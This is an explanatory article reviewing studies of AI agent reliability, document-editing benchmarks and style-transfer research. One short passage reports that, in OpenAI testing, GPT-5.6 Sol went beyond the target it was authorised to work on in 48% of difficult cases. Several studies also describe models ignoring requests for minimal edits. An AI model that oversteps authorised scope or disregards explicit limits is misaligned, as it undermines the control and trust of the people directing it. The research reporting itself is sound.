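METR says the trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons are very similar, and it expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argued that the two trends had begun to diverge. Between the GPT-5 and early 2026 estimates, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon a little under fourfold, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that both may have grown at the same rate.

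METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending its fitted curves that far gives roughly 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 45 seconds for the best public models of early 2026. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, so they only roughly illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

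### Does reliability rise with capability?

There is a mathematical reason to expect reliability to follow accuracy eventually. For any average score, pass^8 is lowest when every task is equally uncertain, as with the erratic model, and highest when each task either always or never works. As the average rises, these two limits move together:

| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
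|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 98% | 85% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Current models have reached the lower rows of this table on some tests. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, where models answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had reached that score on only four. If runs are independent and Astra tried each question on those ten benchmarks eight times, it would solve at least 85% of the questions all eight times.

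The tracker also gives some support to this view. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. The least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability, and the most reliable agent, which is 74.6% accurate, scores 0.87.

But most of that difference comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own failures. An agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%. Between the two agents at the ends of the reliability ranking, predictability rises by 0.41, consistency by 0.10 and robustness by only 0.02, though robustness started at 0.92 and had little room to rise. The correlation is real, but it is weak evidence that more capable agents fail in more orderly ways.

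The 80% horizon is better evidence. It more than tripled in about seven months, so users could hand over much longer tasks at the same risk of failure. Models have also become better at staying within their instructions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports testing whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Rabanser and colleagues also found that recent models broke fewer rules.

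Agents are failing less often on many tasks, but there is much weaker evidence that they can tell when they have failed. Neither the tracker nor METR's list of horizons includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 yet, so it is unclear whether the newest models have improved at this.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues say they don't believe agents will reach perfect reliability in three years, even though their own trend would if extended in a straight line. This is because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also argue that an agent acting alone where mistakes are costly needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% accuracy and once every hundred days at 99.999%.

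## How reliably do models edit a text?

Requests to edit or critique a text make up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages, and even a simple one can involve three separate demands. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, give the example of an analyst who asks an AI agent to correct California's electricity total for January, which the workbook lists as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent has to change that number, update the slide chart and written conclusions that depend on it, and leave the raw records, the other states and the other months alone.

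Wu and Wu call it under-editing when an agent misses a necessary change, and over-editing when it changes something it should have left alone. An agent can easily avoid one of these errors if it ignores the other. If it alters only a single number, it won't damage the rest of the file, but it will leave the chart wrong. Rewriting freely makes it more likely to catch the outdated conclusion, but also to spoil something else.

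When someone pastes a report into a chat and asks for a corrected version, the model normally rewrites the whole report token by token, including the paragraphs nobody asked it to change. If it copied each token with 99.99% accuracy and its errors were independent, a 3,000-token report would come through one rewrite intact 74% of the time and 20 successive rewrites about 0.25% of the time. The errors may also be hard to see, because a model that fails to copy a passage exactly may paraphrase it, as in Feucht and colleagues' experiment, and a fluent paraphrase doesn't look like a mistake.

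### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and Python code. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

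Grading an edit would normally require someone to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a second instruction can undo. In one environment, the first instruction is to split a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge those files back into one in date order. If the model does both perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger. Some edits would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, so the instructions include recording it in a separate file. The model receives each instruction in a new session, so it can't look back at the original.

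A program then compares the reconstructed document with the original and calculates a reconstruction score, which is 100% if the program finds no change in meaning. Each domain has its own program, which breaks the document into meaningful parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

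The researchers put 19 models through ten round trips each, or 20 interactions. These are the average scores for six of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | First score compounded ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
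| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 1% |

The last column shows how much would remain if every round trip did as much proportional damage as the first. Gemini kept 96.8% after one round trip, which would compound to 72% after ten, but it finished with 80.9%. All six models lost content more slowly than this calculation predicts. The first score was still a poor predictor of the last, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level and finished 16 points apart.

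The slower loss makes sense if some documents are much harder for a model than others. On the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini's runs had what Laban and colleagues call a critical failure, a drop of at least 10 points. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 49% of runs would have had one by the end. Only 38% did, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain documents. Most environments also had fewer than ten tasks, so the model repeated some edits it may already have done successfully.

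Critical failures accounted for 86% of Gemini's total loss and 81% of GPT 5.4's. A model may therefore return a document almost perfectly several times and then ruin part of it in a single edit, rather than steadily accumulating small copying errors as in the calculation above. A user who finds no errors in the first few edits has learned little about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice than a missing section.

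Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions, the level at which the researchers consider a model ready for this kind of work. Gemini reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues point out that LLMs tend to do best in fields where a program can check the answer, because developers can use that check as a training signal. Recipes have no equivalent of a compiler, which rejects broken programs, so no automatic check would catch an error such as four times too much butter.

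Scores also depended on the test conditions. GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In a longer experiment with 100 interactions, its score fell below 60% and was still declining at the end.

Four GPT models did worse when researchers gave them a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run code. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1's from 49.5% to 40.4%. The researchers had expected the tools to help, since a model that can run code doesn't have to retype the whole document. But the models often used the tools to retype it anyway. GPT 4.1 edited by running code only 10% of the time, and GPT 5.4 45% of the time. The experiment shows that giving models tools is not enough to improve their editing, but it doesn't show what happens when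 a model has to make small, targeted changes.

### What the reconstruction score leaves out

In May 2026, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, in response to discussion of the paper. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test of editing with little human checking between steps. It does not measure overall capability, task completion or user satisfaction. The harness was also much simpler than commercial products, which may check their own work or use tools built for one kind of file. Microsoft argues that such systems can reduce the damage, but gives no figures.

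Most of the edits in the test reorganise a document, and the paper found that splitting, merging and classifying were harder than local changes to the text. The results therefore don't show that a model asked to fix 20 typos in a letter would damage a quarter of it.

The test may also overstate how well models edit, because a model can score high by preserving the content even if the edit itself is poor. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 editing steps, it classified about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction. A half-finished edit is usually easier to undo, so it can raise the score.

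### Changes that follow from other changes

Changing one fact in a document can make other sentences false. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models find those sentences. Kruthof used a program to generate research papers from lists of facts, so he knew which sentences depended on which fact. He then had a model reword the papers to sound more natural. Each of the 122 test items asks for one change, after which about 16 sentences need updating.

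In one item, the number of documents in a dataset falls from 215 to 80. The model has to replace the number wherever it appears and change "medium-scale" to "small-scale". It also has to find the paper's phrases "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "a few hundred items", which don't fit a dataset of 80 documents.

Models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". In the 461 harder cases, which used looser wording, the five systems updated between 14.8% and 70.5%. The best system used Claude Opus, and asking Opus to write a short plan before editing reduced its score to 55.5%. The plan may have omitted some sentences that Opus would have caught while rewriting, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

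These papers are artificial, and another model graded many of the looser rewordings for correctness. A human rater mostly agreed with its grades on a sample of 64 sentences. The problem is common in real papers. Kruthof had a model search 199 recent papers on language technology, and it found descriptions that depended on a specific number in 37% of them.

Wu and Wu describe similar mistakes by WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. In one document, it changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time. In another, it correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition that the supplier must first provide a valid invoice. Someone who searched either document for the new number would find it and might assume the edit was complete.

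### Sixty lines to fix one

In programming, over-editing can go unnoticed because the rewritten code still works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a function with an error in one line. Changing that line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them checks and data conversions that no test required. Its version also passed every test.

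To measure this, the researchers took 400 working Python functions and put one or two small bugs in each, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which was a single token in half the cases. They counted the tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version of the function, and subtracted the same figure for the smallest repair. A score of zero means the model changed no more than necessary.

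The average score across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195, so the models changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, repaired 82% of the functions but scored 0.299, more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Opus also repaired a high share of the functions, so successful repairs don't require large edits.

The researchers then added a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell by a third, to 0.131, and GPT-5.5's fell to 0.159. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. This suggests many models can make small repairs but don't do so by default. Zhu and colleagues think models treat the existing code as unreliable and rewrite it to be more robust, which might be welcome in a first draft but is a nuisance in code that a team already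 relies on.

Neither longer reasoning nor larger models reliably reduced over-editing, but training can. When the researchers rewarded a model for small, correct repairs, its excess editing averaged only 0.050 on types of bug it hadn't trained on.

Some large edits are reasonable alternatives, but in a sample of 100 repairs with a high excess, human reviewers judged that 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary changes. Even harmless additions take time to review. The functions in this experiment averaged about ten lines, and their bugs required no changes elsewhere. In a larger program, an instruction to preserve the code might make a model miss necessary changes.

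### Edits that change what the writer meant

An essay has no tests to run, as a program does, so an edit can be compared only with what the author intended. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

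The researchers converted each draft and revision into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each revision had moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved further and in much the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. The shift was large even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

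In one serious case, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *disadvantages* did not outweigh the *advantages*, and that America was not ready. The reversed comparison no longer supports the conclusion, and Claude Haiku also removed the "perhaps".

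The measurements are less conclusive than the example. They reflect wording and style as well as meaning, so they can show a large change in an essay whose argument stayed the same. The models tested were also small and inexpensive. The results are good evidence that these models ignored the limits in the prompt, but they don't measure how often the models reversed someone's argument.

Someone worried about this might ask a second model to check the rewrite. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this kind of check in November 2026. He changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the original meaning. In the first condition, the claim was the only change. In the second, a model had also reworded everything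 around it. The third used the same reworded passages, but with instructions to check things like certainty, frequency and scope.

These are the shares of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved:

| Judge | Only the claim changed | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
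| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

When Kaliutau compared the same passages across conditions, rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, even though the altered sentence was identical each time. In one case, DeepSeek approved the passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". The checklist then cut wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 points.

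Kaliutau planted these changes, so the audit doesn't show how often models introduce them. The only hint comes from a review of 24 of the reworded passages, in which 20 had a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one, even though the instructions were to keep every claim. The test also doesn't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject, because its only harmless change was a new heading.

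Translation allows a more direct comparison with professional editors. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, used a dataset in which people had translated 960 English passages into 54 languages, and other people had then revised the translations where necessary. The researchers gave the first translations to six open-weight models and asked them to do the revising. The models changed between 87% and 99% of the passages. In the same comparison, human revisers changed 52%. (The paper also gives a figure of 43%, averaged across language pairs.)

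The models also differed from people in which translations they revised. People were slightly more likely to revise a translation that followed the English closely, while the models were slightly more likely to revise one that was already freer and more idiomatic.

Changing nearly everything didn't always make the translations worse. On an automatic measure where lower is better, the human drafts scored 3.02 and the versions revised by Gemma 4 31B scored 2.76 to 2.90. Revisions by the smallest Gemma model scored close to the human drafts, and those by the Qwen and Olmo models scored worse. The prompt also asked for improvements to quality, so the models had some reason to make changes. But a publisher who hires a reviser also wants to know which passages needed attention, and a model that changes 95% of the passages gives almost no information about that.

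### What tools, prompts and newer models have fixed

The most dependable way to protect the rest of a document is to have the model specify a small change and let ordinary software apply it. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares this method with rewriting the whole file, using configuration files, which hold the settings for computer systems. When the models rewrote the whole file, a small one changed settings it should have left alone 97.6% of the time, while Claude Sonnet made a faithful edit 97.6% of the time. When software applied the change, every edit was exact with either model. Rewriting with Sonnet was almost as reliable but cost much more, because the model had to generate the entire file for each edit.

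Targeted edits can also fail, even when the model makes no mistake. In a common method, the model gives a piece of the existing text and its replacement, and software finds that piece and replaces it. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this method with edits known to be correct, to rule out model error. The method still produced the right file only 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the collection of documents, because the text to be replaced sometimes appeared in more than one place. Using line numbers solves that problem but takes more tokens.

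Protecting the rest of the document also doesn't make the requested change correct. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that limits a model to small patches in a research paper and rejects any patch that stops the paper from compiling. When the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the patched version to a rewritten section in all 16 comparisons. In a larger test, however, only about 85% of the accepted patches fully fixed the fault by a strict check. Rewriting is also better than patching when new information affects the whole text. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) reports that local repairs worked well for news summaries with an outdated number, but that writing a new summary was better when later events changed the story.

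Editing a formatted document can also damage the file in ways that editing plain text can't. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on formatting changes in Word. Some agents unpacked the document, edited its internal code and put it back together so badly that Word rejected the file or ignored the changes. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, got every requested detail right in 62.9% of tasks when the instructions listed them all. People managed only 50.0% on the same test, mostly because they overlooked one of the details. When Claude had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, it succeeded in only 40.7% of tasks, and it left everything else intact in 89.6%.

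Changing the prompt helps with some editing problems but not others. A short request to preserve the original reduced over-editing of code, and a checklist made models much better at noticing altered claims. But asking only for grammar corrections did not stop small models from rewriting essays, and asking for a plan made Opus worse at finding the consequences of a change.

Newer models preserve content better than older ones. GPT 4o kept 14.7% of a document's content over the 20 interactions in DELEGATE-52, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, kept 71.5%. The study predates GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, so its scores probably understate what the best models can do now. Progress on over-editing is less consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that some new releases made larger repairs than the models they replaced.

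Wu and Wu's results from September 2026 include one system from the latest generation, OpenAI's Codex with a model labelled gpt-6-sol. It made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy, single-file tasks but passed only 42 in full, because in the other eight a hidden worksheet had become visible. This is harmless in many workbooks, but it could expose salaries or profit margins that someone had hidden before sending the file to a client.

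The 50 hard tasks each involved a large spreadsheet, a presentation of more than 100 slides and a long document. None of the three systems, including Codex, passed any of them. Every output missed at least one required update, so collateral damage was not the only problem. The checks are strict, though, and nobody has compared them with human judgments. In one of the medium tasks, a check rejected a figure from Codex because it was more precise than the rounded figure in the answer key. On the hard tasks, Codex averaged 51 points out of 100 for partial success, so its work might save someone time, but that person would still have to find what was missing or wrong in all three files.

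## How well do models rewrite a text in another style?

In style transfer, a model should change how a text is written but keep its content. A user might want a complaint in a politer tone, or a speech that sounds like their own earlier ones. The wording can change throughout, whereas a model asked to correct a letter should keep most of the original wording.

A text's style is often hard to separate from its content. *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about an old man standing in the street in "a weatherbeaten brown coat". Asked to make it more melodramatic, the model wrote of "a grizzled old man, the light of life faded from his sunken eyes", dropping the coat and adding the sunken eyes. The original offers little to be melodramatic about, so a melodramatic version needs new detail.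 That may be what the writer of a short story wants, but in a witness statement it would be a fabrication.

A particular person's style is even harder to isolate. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes each author *a* with two probability distributions. *C*ₐ covers what the author tends to write about, and *S*ₐ(*t* | *c*) is the chance that the author expresses content *c* as text *t*. A reader sees only the finished texts, which follow the combined distribution *T*ₐ(*t*) = ∫*S*ₐ(*t* | *c*) d*C*ₐ(*c*). If an author has written only about football, in short, blunt sentences, their texts don't show how they would write about a funeral.

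### From trained systems to plain requests

Before LLMs, developers usually trained a system for particular changes of style, such as informal to formal. This required either matching pairs of sentences or a large collection of text in each style, so users could choose only from the styles the developers had prepared.

Reif and colleagues wanted a general model to rewrite text in any style described in plain words. Given only an instruction, Google's LaMDA, a model with 137 billion weights, produced no valid rewrite in 25.4% of cases and might compliment the user on their writing instead. The researchers then added several rewritten sentences to the prompt, each with a different instruction and none in the style they were about to request. Invalid answers fell to 0.6%. The examples established that the task was rewriting, so the last instruction could name any style.

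Six professional raters scored rewrites of 50 sentences in each of six unusual styles, such as "more comic" or "include a metaphor". They rated the model's rewrites almost as highly as the researchers' own. The team also built the method into a story editor and gave it to 30 people from a creative writing group, who made 333 requests. The requests included "more Dickensian", "less diabolical" and "about mining", the last of which is a change of subject rather than style.

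*Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) reports that even models as small as GPT-2 could rewrite text in arbitrary styles without further training.

For broad styles such as sentiment and formality, prompting soon matched trained systems in some respects. Raters scored LaMDA's prompted rewrites about as highly as those by humans and two earlier trained systems. In an automatic test, LaMDA's rewrites had the requested sentiment 90.6% of the time, against 85.9% for one of the trained systems. But they scored only 10.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human versions, against 55.1 for the trained system. Reif and colleagues think the low score arose because LaMDA tended to add information, and they concluded that systems trained on a style would produce it more reliably.

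Sentiment is also an odd test of style transfer, because turning "that is an ugly dress" into something positive reverses what the speaker claims. A model can therefore do well at this task without being able to change a text's style while keeping its content.

### Three scores and how they mislead

Researchers generally score a rewrite on how well it matches the requested style, how much of the content it keeps, and how fluent it is.

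To measure style match for an individual author, they often use a program that guesses who wrote a text. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, checked what such a program was responding to. They used abstracts by 203 authors of AI papers, and had a small model write new abstracts from outlines of the papers. These are the shares that the program attributed to the target author:

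| Abstracts | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|
| The author's own | 53.2% |
| Written by the model from the same papers, with no information about the author | 31.0% |
| Written by the model from other authors' papers, in the target author's style | 0.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% |

The model in the second row had no information about the author's style, yet it scored 31.0%, which is 58% of the score for the author's real abstracts. Most of the score therefore came from the subject of the paper, though Popp and colleagues warn against treating the 31.0% as pure content or the remaining 22.2 points as pure style. The result in the third row is also ambiguous, because either the model failed to carry the style to a new subject or the program failed to detect it there.

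Human judges don't easily solve this problem. In *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), human ratings of style had almost no correlation with an automatic style score (0.10). But the raters barely agreed with one another, so their ratings can't show whether the automatic score was wrong.

A rewrite can score well for preserving content even when it is nonsense. Thillainathan and colleagues used a score that estimates whether two texts imply each other, where 1 is best. In their example, a speaker says "I want to tell you something" and then "I want to tell you all". One system's rewrite repeated "tell you all" five times in a row and scored 0.80. GPT-5.1 produced a sensible, rather old-fashioned version in which the speaker offers to "lay it bare before every one of you", and it scored 0.77. A model can also get a perfect content score by returning the original unchanged.

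Fluency scores are biased against faithful imitation of an author's style. Popp and colleagues rejected perplexity, a common choice, because it rewards predictable text, even when the text is repetitive. They had an LLM choose between each generated abstract and the author's real one, and it chose the plain model's version 97.9% of the time. A perfect imitation of the author would win only about half of these comparisons, so a score near 98% is evidence that the judge favors the model's own way of writing, which style transfer is supposed to replace.

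### Away from one author, but not towards another

Current models are good at removing a writer's style and poor at supplying someone else's. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, tested this on sentences from Reddit, blogs and news articles. The models saw a few examples by the target author and rewrote another person's sentences to match. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

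| Source and model | Moved away from original author | Moved towards target author | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Reddit, GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Blogs, GPT-4-turbo | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Blogs, GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| News, GPT-4-turbo | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| News, GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.4 changed the sentences more than the older model did and lost more of their meaning, but on blogs it ended up further from the target style. Scores in the "towards" column are low partly because the scale is demanding, since the researchers' own specially trained system reached only 0.10 to 0.18. The meaning score is the same kind that gave the repetitive sentence above 0.80. Still, these results don't suggest that newer general models are steadily getting better at this task.

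Other studies ask a model to write something new in a person's style, which avoids the difficulty of preserving a source text. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, did this for 400 ordinary writers. They summarised a real text, gave the model the summary and five other texts by the same person, and asked it to write the piece. A program then judged whether the new version and the real one had the same author. The ranges below cover six models with examples and four without, all of them now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash:

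| Kind of writing | Judged same author, with five examples | With no examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Online forums | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The near-perfect result for news is weak evidence that models can imitate a journalist's style, because models that had never seen the journalist's writing passed almost as often (last column). This is presumably because the summary gave them the right subject and most news stories follow similar conventions. On blogs, the program usually attributed the model's version to someone else. Differences in content are unlikely to explain these failures, since the model's version covered the same content as the real post.

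Giving the models ten examples instead of two made very little difference. Choosing examples on the same subject as the new text lowered the attribution scores, perhaps because a narrow selection shows less of how the person writes. An AI detector classified most of the imitations as machine-written, but almost none of the real texts.

### The imitator that copied

A later comparison, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), used newer models. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers, it gave each model three of the person's reviews and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A program trained to recognise authors then measured the distance between the texts. An imitation passed if its distance from the person's reviews was below the cut-off that best separates pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

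Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical reviewers, because the researchers chose reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent, and most of the models did better with more consistent reviewers.

Gemini's lead came largely from reusing the reviewers' sentences. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the examples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's review had the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". When the prompt forbade copying, Gemini still produced 690 exact matches.

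Some repetition is part of how people write, though. The reviewers had favourite phrases they used for quite different products, and most of the other models reused those phrases less than the reviewers did. A good imitation would have to repeat only the habitual phrases, and an overall similarity score doesn't show whether a model has done that.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found the same problem when models rewrote existing texts. Simple prompts led to high style scores because the models copied wording from the sample, so the researchers excluded those results when comparing methods.

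### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on one author's work can produce much better imitations than prompting. The strongest evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), who hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each piece was up to 450 words and followed a detailed description of its content.

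GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. The expert writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI pieces without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw a passage by the real author.

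The paper reports odds ratios, such as 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned model when experts judged style. That sounds like eight choices for the AI to every one against, but the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI piece by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference. The experts in fact chose the AI piece about 74% of the time, or nearly three times in four. The prompted figures below come from converting the paper's other odds ratios in the same way:

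| Share choosing the AI piece | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |

Experts disliked the prompted imitations and preferred the fine-tuned ones. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted pieces as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers link this difference partly to clichés, which helped identify the prompted pieces as AI-written. They also checked for copying and found little overlap between the fine-tuned pieces and the authors' original passages.

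The study compared AI imitations with imitations by talented writers, so it doesn't show that readers prefer the AI to Han Kang herself. General readers also rarely agreed with one another, especially about the prompted pieces, and 450 words is too short to test whether a model can sustain a voice for a whole book. Even so, the prompted and fine-tuned results differ so much that a bad imitation from a chat prompt is weak evidence about what the underlying model could do.

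Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text, but it required everything the author had published, and most people have far less text to train on. Popp and colleagues tried to reduce the amount needed from each person by fine-tuning one small model on many scientists' abstracts, then giving it three abstracts by the scientist it should imitate. The author-guessing program attributed 49.8% of the model's abstracts to the right scientist, close to the 53.2% for real abstracts. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 28.1% when given three examples, slightly worse than when given none.

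The fine-tuned model's abstracts won 38.1% of comparisons with the real ones, down from 97.9% for the plain model. Popp and colleagues describe this as giving up quality for style, and they found frequent repetition when they read the abstracts. But a perfect imitation would win about 50%, so successful imitation would account for much of the fall. The loss of quality is probably closer to the 12-point shortfall from 50% than to the full 60-point drop.

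Thillainathan and colleagues trained small sets of add-on weights for writers with plenty of text, then used 16 short samples from a new writer to learn how to blend them. Their system moved text twice as far towards the target style as GPT-5.1 with the same 16 samples in its prompt (0.16 against 0.08), and kept about as much of the meaning. In a human evaluation of style with a baseline of 0.5, it scored 0.63 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40.

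### Lost clauses and burning desires

Models tend to leave things out when they rewrite a text in a terse style. In one of Thillainathan and colleagues' examples, a man says "I will" and goes off through a gate. A compact rewrite begins "He replied, then swiftly exited through a gate", which omits the only words he spoke. Their system was one of the best at preserving meaning, but they report that it tends to drop clauses from long passages. It also changes too little when the source is already plain, and copies verse almost word for word.

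When models rewrite text in an elaborate style, they tend to add content that wasn't in the original, because the extra words have to be about something. In another system's rewrite, the speaker who wanted to tell everyone something instead had "a burning desire to share with you everything". Reif and colleagues often saw invented content, and their model's rewrites averaged 107 characters, compared with 66 for the originals. They point out that inventing content can be an advantage in creative writing.

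These are individual examples, so they don't show how often either error occurs or how strongly it depends on the target style. Length alone can also distort the scores. Tran and colleagues report that TinyStyler, a system trained to imitate authors, made short texts 2.3 to 4.4 times as long. Longer texts give a style-matching program more text to analyze, so some of TinyStyler's apparent success may come from the added length.

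An invented detail in a restyled text is harder to spot than an unrequested change in an ordinary revision, because the user expects every sentence to look different. To find one, the user has to compare the claims in the two texts one by one.

### Making a draft sound like yourself

Many people would rather fix the style by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people doing writing tasks where they felt their own voice mattered, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants wrote alone for some tasks. For others, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

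The editing partly worked. By an automatic measure of style, it moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards each participant's unassisted writing, and away from typical model text. The drafts moved more towards the participant's own style than towards other people's, so participants did more than make them sound generally human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another shortened a phrase about a spirit "whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own.

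The edited drafts were still much closer to model text than to the participants' own writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than what the same person wrote alone. Participants did not seem to notice this. On average, they rated the edited drafts as true to their style as the texts they had written themselves, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style matters.

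The participants may have missed traces of the model that a spouse or close friend would catch. The automatic measure may also be counting features that nobody thinks of as part of their voice. It relied on only a couple of unassisted texts per person, written for different tasks, so it may have judged someone's wedding vows against their apology. Baumler and colleagues did not ask anyone who knew the participants to read the results, though for wedding vows such a reader's opinion matters more than the score.

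## How well do models play a role and keep to it?

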